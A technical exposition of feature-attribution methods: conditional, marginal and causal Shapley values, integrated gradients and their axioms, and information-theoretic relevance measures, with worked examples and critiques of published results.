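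They also report that conditional scores violate linearity, but linearity holds as long as the list of features stays fixed, and their example changes the list. When $y$ is the only feature of the model $y^2$, it scores 22.5, and it scores nothing in the model $x$, whose only feature is $x$. In the combined model $y^2 + x$, $y$ scores 13.25 instead of 22.5. If both features are included in every model, $y$ scores 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to 13.25.

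The feature list affects conditional scores. Without $X_3$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the running example each have a conditional score of 0.375. Adding $X_3$, a copy of $X_1$, lowers the score of $X_1$ to 1/6 and raises that of $X_2$ to 5/12. $X_1$ and its copy together score 1/3, less than $X_1$ did alone. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any duplicated feature and warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers, depending on whether they list a sensitive feature alongside a perfect proxy for it.

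The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model gave non-zero weights to three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven had fixed-baseline scores of zero but non-zero conditional scores.

Part of that credit may be an artefact of estimation. Their method computes a conditional expectation by averaging over the training rows that match the input exactly. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, any one feature identifies the patient, so the first feature added always gets all the credit and all ten scores are equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data has this effect. They tried counting near matches as matches, but the scores then changed with the definition of "near".

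Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. They estimated the conditional expectations from the features' means and covariances rather than from exact matches. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses, such as waist circumference. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its proxies, though a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

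### Scores computed from inputs that never occur

Marginal scores avoid crediting unused features, but computing them means running the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set where the third feature is the product of the first two. To measure the joint contribution of the first two, the marginal method keeps their values and draws the third from elsewhere in the data. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third should be 6, but the drawn value could be −1. The scores then depend partly on the model's output for this impossible input.

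In the running example, marginal scores can depend on inputs that never occur. The rival model that reads $X_2$ and $X_3$ but not $X_1$ differs from the original only at the impossible inputs (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), yet its marginal scores are (0, 0.375, 0.375). If $X_3$ is race and $X_1$ is neighbourhood, a lender could replace the rival model with the original and cut the marginal score for race from 0.375 to zero without changing any applicant's decision. Conditional scores are (1/6, 5/12, 1/6) for both models.

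According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues (2020) deliberately exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminate on a protected feature when the input looks like real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs generated by KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method. The resulting explanations make the model appear fair. An auditor who relies on marginal scores must therefore assume either that the model's owner is honest or that the artificial inputs are hard to tell from real ones. Conditional scores prevent this attack because they are computed on realistic inputs, but in the lender's case they cannot reveal which of the two models is in use.

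Covert and colleagues have a more theoretical objection to the marginal version. If $v(S)$ is a prediction made from partial information, it should obey the rules of probability, and they argue that only conditional expectations do. In the table, the marginal value is 1/4 when $X_3$ is known to be 1, and 1/2 when $X_1$ is also known to be 1. This violates those rules because $X_3 = 1$ already implies $X_1 = 1$, so the prediction should be the same in both cases. The argument assumes that $v(S)$ is a forecast by someone who has seen part of the input, an assumption that supporters of marginal scores reject.

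### Intervening on the input or on the world

Lundberg and Lee defined their SHAP scores with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, assuming for convenience that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should be defined with marginal expectations, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately made it worse.

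Their argument uses Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. A low barometer reading makes rain more likely, but pushing the needle down does not. Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for setting a variable from outside. Janzing and colleagues apply this to the numbers fed into the model. Normally each number is a copy of some feature of a real object. An intervention replaces the numbers in $S$ and cuts their link to the object, while the rest still come from the data with their usual joint distribution. Hence

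$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

which is the marginal value function. The derivation requires only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs cause the output. It doesn't matter how income and age affect each other in the world. This is why many papers call marginal scores "interventional".

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from the same left-hand side but intervene on the features of the world. Setting one feature may then change others, and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, specifies which:

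$$v(S) = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\; p\left(x_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right) dx_{\bar S}$$

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. On two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the marginal scores are the same, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and mild for winter. Let $x_1$ be the season and $x_2$ the temperature, both measured from their averages. Suppose the model is $\beta x_2$ and the expected temperature for a given season is $\alpha x_1$. The marginal scores are 0 for the season and $\beta x_2$ for the temperature. If the season affects the temperature, the causal scores are $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ for the season and $\beta x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\beta x_1$ for the temperature, so on the winter day the season's score is negative and the temperature's score is higher than its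 marginal score. They can also split each score into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features, and in this example the season's score is entirely indirect.

In the running example, the unused feature $X_3$ gets credit only if it causes $X_1$. If $X_1$ causes $X_3$, or if something else causes both, setting $X_3$ to 1 leaves $X_1$ unchanged. The value function then matches the marginal column of the table, and $X_3$ scores 0. If $X_3$ causes $X_1$, setting $X_3$ to 1 also sets $X_1$ to 1, so the value function matches the conditional column and $X_3$ scores 1/6. An analyst who believes that race influences where people live would draw the second graph. The data cannot determine which graph is correct, because both produce the same four equally likely rows.

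If the analyst also requires causes to be added before their effects, with $X_3$ as the cause, the scores become (0, 5/12, 1/3), so the feature the model never uses receives all the credit that the pair had shared. Heskes and colleagues point out a drawback of this restriction, using a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1. When the output is 1, each bit scores 1/4. If the analyst draws a causal arrow of zero strength from the first bit to the second, the data stay the same but the scores become 0 and 1/2. Causal scores that average over all orders do not change.

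Chen and colleagues summarise the choice as "true to the model" or "true to the data". The model-only scores in their loan experiment were marginal, and the credit-sharing scores in their leukaemia experiment were conditional. That division works well for their two cases, but it doesn't cover an auditor's question about whether a lender's decisions depend on race through neighbourhood. Marginal scores miss this influence. Conditional scores detect it, but they would also credit race if it were correlated with neighbourhood without causally influencing it. Causal scores can distinguish the two situations, but they require a causal graph, which a lender and a regulator may draw differently.

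### Sharing out predictive accuracy

All the value functions so far explain a single output. Covert and colleagues also describe a global version, in which a group of features is worth the accuracy it makes possible across the whole data set:

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(F(X_S), Y\right)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $F(X_S)$ is the prediction with the other features removed, and $\ell$ measures the error. The predictive risk is $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, and the minus sign gives groups of features with lower risk a higher value.

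In the running example, suppose the true outcome always equals the model's output and $\ell$ is the squared error. With no features known, the best constant guess is 1/4 and the risk is 3/16. Knowing any single feature reduces the risk to 1/8, and knowing $X_2$ together with either of the others reduces it to 0. The Shapley scores are (1/24, 5/48, 1/24), in the same 2:5:2 ratio as the conditional scores for the single prediction. These figures assume that removing a feature means taking a conditional expectation. If the analyst uses marginal draws instead, $X_3$ again scores 0, so the choice of how to fill in absent features affects global scores too.

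Raskutti and colleagues define a feature's relevance without the Shapley formula, by comparing the lowest predictive risk that a class of models can achieve with every feature and with that feature missing. In the running example, this gives (0, 1/8, 0). $X_1$ scores zero even though the original model uses it, because a new model could use $X_3$ instead. The Shapley version gives $X_1$ a nonzero score because it also counts what $X_1$ adds when $X_3$ is absent.

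### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Conditional scores are hard to compute in practice because nobody knows the conditional distributions, and each group of features needs its own. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large models trained in advance to make predictions from tables. It describes the conditional version as standard, but practice varies. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the three most common treatments of missing features are a fixed baseline, a background data set (the random baseline) and a "path-dependent" method for decision trees. When the path-dependent method reaches a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Covert and colleagues call this a rough approximation of the conditional distribution. However,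 it cannot credit a feature like $X_3$, because the trees contain no information about features they never use.

Other work makes causal scores easier to compute. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that some interventions are redundant. For instance, once an analyst has fixed a variable's direct causes, setting anything further upstream doesn't affect it. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, train one model that can estimate every intervention the graph allows, instead of deriving a separate formula for each. Both methods need a causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data, but observational data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow, as with $X_1$ and $X_3$.

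Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to all the earlier versions. Marginal scores leave out a feature's indirect effects, and conditional scores can give an effect credit that belongs to its cause. Ordinary causal scores sometimes set an effect to its observed value while its cause is still unknown, which they consider incoherent. If causes must always be added first, a cause never gets credit for what it contributes in combination with its effects. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players, so a feature's direct influence on the output is counted separately from its influence through another feature. They state that no other method meets their four requirements of causality, efficiency, externality and exogeneity. The last two are tailored to the faults they identify, so someone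 who doesn't see these as faults has little reason to switch. They also redefine a dummy as a feature with no influence of its own on the outcome, direct or indirect, which allows credit for features the model never reads.

In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) criticizes both random and conditional substitutes for absent words. A language model had classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu argues that the scores from both methods were mostly wrong about the importance of "plot" and "but" because the substitute words had effects of their own. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%, so "plot" could appear to weaken the negative verdict, although Lu counts it as contributing to that verdict. Lu proposes using substitutes that reveal nothing about the label alone. Lu's explanation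 is convincing, but the claim that the random and conditional rankings were wrong depends on a reference ranking, which Lu selected with a quantitative test from candidates supplied by language researchers.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study scores that explain the true outcome and not a model's output. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes:

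$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

$G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 140 implies a 93% chance of diabetes if $C$ was 60, but only 2% if $C$ was 100, because the large breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley scores therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a health benefit.

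Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature under study while setting the others by intervention. They replace each marginal contribution with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(S)\right]$$

If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. That score is correct for a scientist looking for signs of the disease, but it would mislead someone auditing a diagnostic model, because a good model uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading. The scores also lose completeness, because the contributions are no longer differences within a single game. Breakfast scores zero and the glucose score averages the effect of glucose with and without knowledge of breakfast, so the two scores generally do not add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average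 predicted risk.

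## Integrated gradients and the axioms for continuous inputs

The Shapley scores above treat each feature as either on or off. But a pixel's brightness can take any value in between, and a neural network has a gradient at almost all of those values, so a method for such inputs can track the output as the features change gradually.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

In a linear model, people often judge a feature by its weight times its value. The nearest counterpart for a network is gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output at that input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it fails on a network with one feature:

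$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0, although $x$ is the only feature and accounts for the whole rise.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

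$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. The method cannot explain ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

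Integrated gradients exposed a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the network did not properly combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Since the fault was confirmed in the architecture, this example is better evidence for the method than a heat map that merely looks plausible.

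### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness. Let $g(t) = f(x' + t(x - x'))$ be the output at time $t$ along the path. By the chain rule, $g'(t)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the slope in feature $i$. Integrating that sum gives the total of the scores, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$$

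The proof still holds when the function has kinks, as long as the path only crosses them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where the path runs along a kink. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ lacks partial derivatives at every point on the path from (0,0) to (1,1), so the scores do not exist.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for three further properties:

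- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity(b), the dummy axiom under another name: an unused feature gets a score of 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Gradient times input violates sensitivity(a) in the example above. Integrated gradients satisfies it because, when the input and baseline differ in only one feature, every other feature scores 0 and that feature receives the whole difference in output. Integrated gradients satisfies the other two axioms because it uses only the function's gradients, which don't depend on how a network computes the function.

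Implementation invariance is easier to violate than it sounds. Consider these two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including an output of 1 at (3,1). With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes ratios of finite changes back through the layers, gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Its scores differ because the threshold of 1 is in the outer neuron of the first network, where it shrinks both scores, but in an inner neuron of the second that reads only $x_1$.

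Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule failing for finite changes, but the two sides of the inequality they print are equal, because the middle difference cancels. The problem arises only when a neuron combines several inputs, because its change can then be divided among them in more than one way.

The axiom suits questions about how outputs depend on inputs, but it is a poor requirement for studying how a network computes those outputs internally, because these two networks compute them differently.

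### From random orders to a straight line

Integrated gradients has an older counterpart in the economics of cost sharing, where several participants each demand some amount of a service, $f$ gives the total cost, and the problem is to decide how much to bill each of them. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the relevant theory in 1974 for games with a continuum of tiny players.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating each step as a separate player. Adding the steps in a random order traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. With many steps, nearly every staircase stays close to the straight line between them, because at any point about the same fraction of each feature's steps has been added. For a smooth function, the Shapley scores therefore approach integrated gradients. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies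 on the more general result that Shapley values converge to the Aumann–Shapley value as the partition becomes finer.

The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 216 at (5,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). If each feature moves from its baseline to its final value in one step, $x_1$ adds 125 when it moves first and 215 when it moves second. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$. These are baseline Shapley scores, which are Shapley scores computed with a fixed baseline. With two steps per feature the scores become 175 and 41, and with $m$ steps they are $180 - 10/m$ and $36 + 10/m$. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to (5,1), along which the slope in each feature is $3(6t)^2$. This slope averages 36, so the scores are 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36.

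### Two extensions of the Shapley value

Efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom cannot decide between 170 and 180. Both methods satisfy all four, and so does any weighted average of the two, which already makes infinitely many methods. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add requirements. Both of their uniqueness results keep the earlier condition on units, called affine scale invariance, which also covers a feature's zero point. The results then diverge:

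- Demand monotonicity selects baseline Shapley. As before, raising a feature must not lower its score if the output never falls in response.
- Proportionality selects integrated gradients. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is 0, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

Baseline Shapley violates proportionality in the cubic example, where the values are in the ratio 5:1 but the scores are not. Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With a baseline of 0 and $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ scores 0.5 when its value is 0.5, because it is the smaller feature along the whole path. When $x_1$ increases to 5, its score drops to 0, even though the minimum rises to 1.

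| Function and input, baseline 0 | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5,1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5,1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (1,1,1), $x_3$ unused | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1,1,1), $x_3$ unused | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

For the minimum, Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from their definition. Adding either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and adding both raises it to 1, so the feature added second always contributes 1 and each feature's average is 0.5. Integrated gradients correctly identifies which feature to raise to increase the output, since only $x_2$ limits it, while the Shapley scores of 0.5 correctly reflect the effect of removal, since resetting either feature to 0 brings the output to 0.

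The same distinction applies to an example that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to argue for integrated gradients. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, integrated gradients divides the output 100:1, in proportion to the exponents, while baseline Shapley divides it equally. They consider the equal division naive. It does ignore that a small percentage change in $x_1$ changes the output about 100 times as much as the same change in $x_2$, but setting either variable to 0 makes the whole product 0. They also concede that proportionality is more natural for investors who pool money than for the features of a model.

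The third row of the table is the running example, with $x_1 x_2$ as a smooth version of the model. The function in the fourth row gives the same output as $x_1 x_2$ whenever the features are 0 or 1, but integrated gradients gives different scores for the two functions. So for binary features, the scores depend on the model's behavior at values such as 0.5, which never occur. Baseline Shapley also depends on impossible inputs, such as (1,1,0), but only on ones whose features are all 0 or 1.

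The straight path looks more natural for images. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, with a black baseline, it passes through dimmer copies of the picture, whereas baseline Shapley evaluates patchworks of black and original pixels. The straight path also takes far less computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so baseline Shapley needs 10,000 runs of the network to add them one at a time in a single order.

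### The uniqueness claim and its correction

The straight line is one path among many. A path method follows any route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change that its own movement produces:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that are false as stated: that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

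Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the error in the first claim, which relied on Eric Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. In that setting, a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody receives a negative bill. The theorem covers averages over monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this also allows non-monotone paths.

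Their counterexample is $x_1 x_2$ at (1,0) with a baseline of (0,0). The path goes up to (0,1), across to (1,1) and down to (1,0). The second step adds 1 to the score of $x_1$ and the third subtracts 1 from the score of $x_2$, so the scores are (1, −1). This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average over monotone paths could produce a negative score here, because the function never decreases in either feature. In a second example, the path circles the unit square $n$ times before taking the diagonal to (1,1), and the scores become $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. They add up to 1 for every $n$, so completeness alone does not limit the size of the individual scores.

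Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, including integrated gradients and baseline Shapley.

They found a similar gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's argument reducing model explanation to cost sharing. For a model with one feature, the rule that scores it $f(x') - f(x)$ satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance but gives every score the wrong sign. The same axiom closes this gap. Sundararajan and Najmi's printed uniqueness results also omit completeness. Without it, one could double every score and still satisfy the other axioms.

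The second claim fails because the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values and equal baselines. As Lerma and Lucas noted in 2021, a path can follow the diagonal in those cases and bend in all others. The axiom can't be strengthened to require equal scores for all interchangeable features, because features with different values sometimes need different scores. For example, the scores for $x_1 + x_2$ at (5,1) with a zero baseline must be 5 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead add affine scale invariance, which forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. One can then rescale the problem so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to all the features, and only the diagonal satisfies it.

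Another of their four characterizations replaces proportionality with symmetric monotonicity, a continuous relative of Young's axiom. If the slope in one feature never exceeds the slope in another anywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change must not exceed the second's. In the cubic example the two slopes are always equal, so the scores per unit must be equal, which rules out 170 and 46. For smooth functions, only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still doubt that there is a single best method, and treat the special axioms as a guide to where each method fits.

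More recent work focuses on the path. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that once the path is fixed, the integral above is the only way to divide the change in output among the features. Their main assumption is that a feature's score depends only on its own contribution at each moment along the path. The score must then be the same in a model where that feature contributes the same amounts and the others contribute nothing. By completeness, the feature receives the entire change in that model's output.

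*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists path variants that gradually unblur the image, avoid steep regions or average over many baselines. Zhang and colleagues learn a flow that carries random noise to realistic data with the least total movement, and follow it backwards from the input. In the ideal case, this is integrated gradients with a baseline matched to each input. The theorem leaves the choice of path to the user, and Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report that choice alongside the baseline.

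### How close the scores are to gradient times input

According to Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, completeness, sensitivity(b) and linearity leave little room for methods to differ. If a model depends on one feature, sensitivity(b) gives the others 0 and completeness gives that feature the whole change. By linearity, each feature of a linear model must then score its weight times its distance from the baseline. A smooth model is its tangent plane at the input plus a remainder $R$, so any method $\phi$ that satisfies the three axioms gives

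$$\phi_i(x, f) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x_i') + \phi_i(x, R)$$

With a baseline of 0, the first term is gradient times input. For $d$ features between 0 and 1, the vector of remainder scores has length at most $LdM/2$. $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives, and $L$ is an upper limit on how strongly the scores react to a small change in the model's outputs.

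The bound is weaker than it looks. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives scores of (1, 1), double the integrated-gradients scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but $M$ grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original.

Integrated gradients has no finite $L$. The function $\varepsilon \sin(k(x_1 - x_2))$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$, yet its scores at (1,1) are $\varepsilon k$ and $-\varepsilon k$, which grow in magnitude without bound as $k$ increases. However, a direct calculation shows that the method differs from the gradient by at most $M/2$ times the distance from baseline to input. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1,1), both this bound and the actual difference are about 0.71. Earlier experiments found that common methods resemble gradient times input on ReLU networks, but curvature bounds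 cannot explain why.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too rigid, and keep only linearity. They start from functions simple enough to score by intuition, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the box runs from $a$ to $b$ in the first and from $c$ to $d$ in the second. The first feature scores $d - c$ if its value lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. The second scores $b - a$ if its value lies between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. The first feature's score depends on the box's width in the second because, if the box spans nearly the whole range of the second feature, almost any value of that feature falls within it, and the output depends almost entirely on the first.

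A patchwork of small boxes can approximate any continuous model. Adding up the boxes' scores and shrinking the boxes gives

$$\phi_1(x, f) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy$$

This is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies uniformly. Other scores for the boxes give averages over the data, including the conditional expectation of the output given one feature. Choosing an attribution method then means choosing how to weight the model's outputs across the input space.

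Without sensitivity(b), however, unused features get credit again. Extended to three features, the uniform version gives the running example scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The 0.25 for $X_3$ is the average of $x_1 x_2$ over all inputs, and any feature the model ignored would get the same score. Subtracting that average from every score gives (0.25, 0.25, 0). These scores sum to 0.5, but the output is 0.75 above its average.

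## Relevance as information about the outcome

Most of the scores so far explain the output of a trained model. A biologist who measures gene activity in cancer patients may instead want to know which genes are related to the disease, and use the model only as a tool for finding them. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) calls this the scientist scenario and contrasts it with the engineer scenario, in which the model itself is under study. If two genes always rise and fall together, they are equally important to the scientist, even if the model uses only one of them.

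Mutual information fits the scientist's question because it depends only on how the features and the outcome $Y$ vary together, not on any model.

### Information alone and information given the rest

The marginal relevance of a feature $X_j$ is $I(X_j;Y)$, the information it provides about $Y$ on its own. Its conditional relevance is $I(X_j;Y \mid X_{-j})$, the information it adds when all the other features, $X_{-j}$, are known. Raskutti and colleagues use these terms. "Marginal" here is unrelated to the marginal Shapley values discussed earlier.

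The two measures can disagree completely, as in the earlier coin example. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits and $Y$ is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, each feature carries 0 bits about $Y$ on its own and 1 bit given the other, which is called synergy. If $X_2$ and $Y$ are instead both copies of $X_1$, each feature carries 1 bit on its own and 0 bits given the other, which is called redundancy.

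In the running example, suppose again that the true outcome equals the model's output. The outcome is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The outcome is certain when a feature is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that feature is 1. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so each feature alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the outcome.

| Outcome | Feature | Bits alone | Bits given all others | Bits from all together |
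|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Either | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$, with $X_2$ a copy | Either | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running example | $X_1$ | 0.311 | 0 | 0.811 |
| | $X_2$ | 0.311 | 0.5 | |
| | $X_3$ | 0.311 | 0 | |

Neither kind of score adds up to the total in any of the three cases, so neither satisfies completeness. The conditional scores have the same pattern as the earlier predictive-risk scores of (0, 1/8, 0). If error is measured by logarithmic loss in bits, conditional relevance is exactly how much the lowest possible error rises without the feature.

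Raskutti and colleagues show that several fairness criteria can be written in terms of these quantities, with the model's prediction or a protected attribute as the outcome. Demographic parity requires that a protected attribute such as race carry no information about the prediction. Equalized odds requires that it carry none once the true outcome is known. If $X_3$ is race in the running example, the model violates demographic parity by 0.311 bits but satisfies equalized odds, because its predictions are always correct. A test for proxies measures how much information a feature carries about race beyond what the other features provide, which is 1 bit for $X_1$. If the lender recorded $X_1$ twice, however, each copy would score 0, so the test can miss a duplicated proxy.

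### Strong and weak relevance

George John, Ron Kohavi and Karl Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, sorted features into grades instead of scoring them. They stated their definitions in terms of probabilities, which translate into bits as follows:

- A feature is strongly relevant if $I(X_j;Y \mid X_{-j}) > 0$.
- It is weakly relevant if that quantity is 0 but $I(X_j;Y \mid X_S) > 0$ for some smaller group $S$ of the other features, possibly the empty one.
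- It is irrelevant if it adds nothing to any group.

In the running example, $X_2$ is strongly relevant, and $X_1$ and $X_3$ are weakly relevant. A feature can be weakly relevant even when both scores are 0. Suppose the XOR data include a copy of $X_1$. Then $X_1$ carries 0 bits about the outcome on its own, because of the synergy, and 0 bits given all the other features, because of the copy. But it carries 1 bit given only $X_2$, so it is weakly relevant, unlike a column of pure noise.

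A Markov blanket of $Y$ is a set of features that, once known, makes the remaining features uninformative about $Y$. Many authors reserve the term for the smallest such set. Every blanket contains all the strongly relevant features. If every combination of feature values can occur, the strongly relevant features form a blanket by themselves, because changing the others one at a time does not alter the probabilities of the outcome. In the running example, some combinations never occur. Both $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_2, X_3\}$ are smallest blankets, and $X_2$, the only feature in both, leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about $Y$ on its own.

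In a causal graph that accounts for all the dependence in the data, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, it therefore contains the glucose reading and breakfast. Breakfast is strongly relevant even though it carries no information about diabetes on its own.

### Partial information decomposition

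Paul Williams and Randall Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed measuring redundancy and synergy separately. For two features, they divide the information into a redundant part $R$, a part $U_1$ or $U_2$ unique to each feature, and a synergistic part $S$:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns. A feature's conditional relevance minus its marginal relevance is $S - R$, so mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either. For $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the running example, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

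Williams and Beer therefore add a definition of redundancy. For each value of the outcome, they calculate how much information each feature provides about that value and take the smaller amount, then average these minimums over the outcome's values. In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide equal amounts, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits, the unique parts are 0 and the synergy is 0.5 bits. This redundancy is surprisingly high for two independent coin flips. Even more surprisingly, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy when the outcome is the pair $(X_1, X_2)$, although each feature determines a different half of the pair.

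Virgil Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness*, count information as redundant only if it can be computed from either feature alone. Independent bits have no such information in common, so in the running example the redundancy is 0, each feature has 0.311 unique bits, and the synergy is 0.189 bits. But this definition can also make the synergy negative. Suppose $Y$ equals $X_1$, a fair bit, and $X_2$ is a copy with a 10% chance of error. Nothing computed from one feature can be computed exactly from the other, so the redundancy is again 0. The unique parts are 1 and 0.531 bits, so the synergy must be −0.531 bits for the total to be 1.

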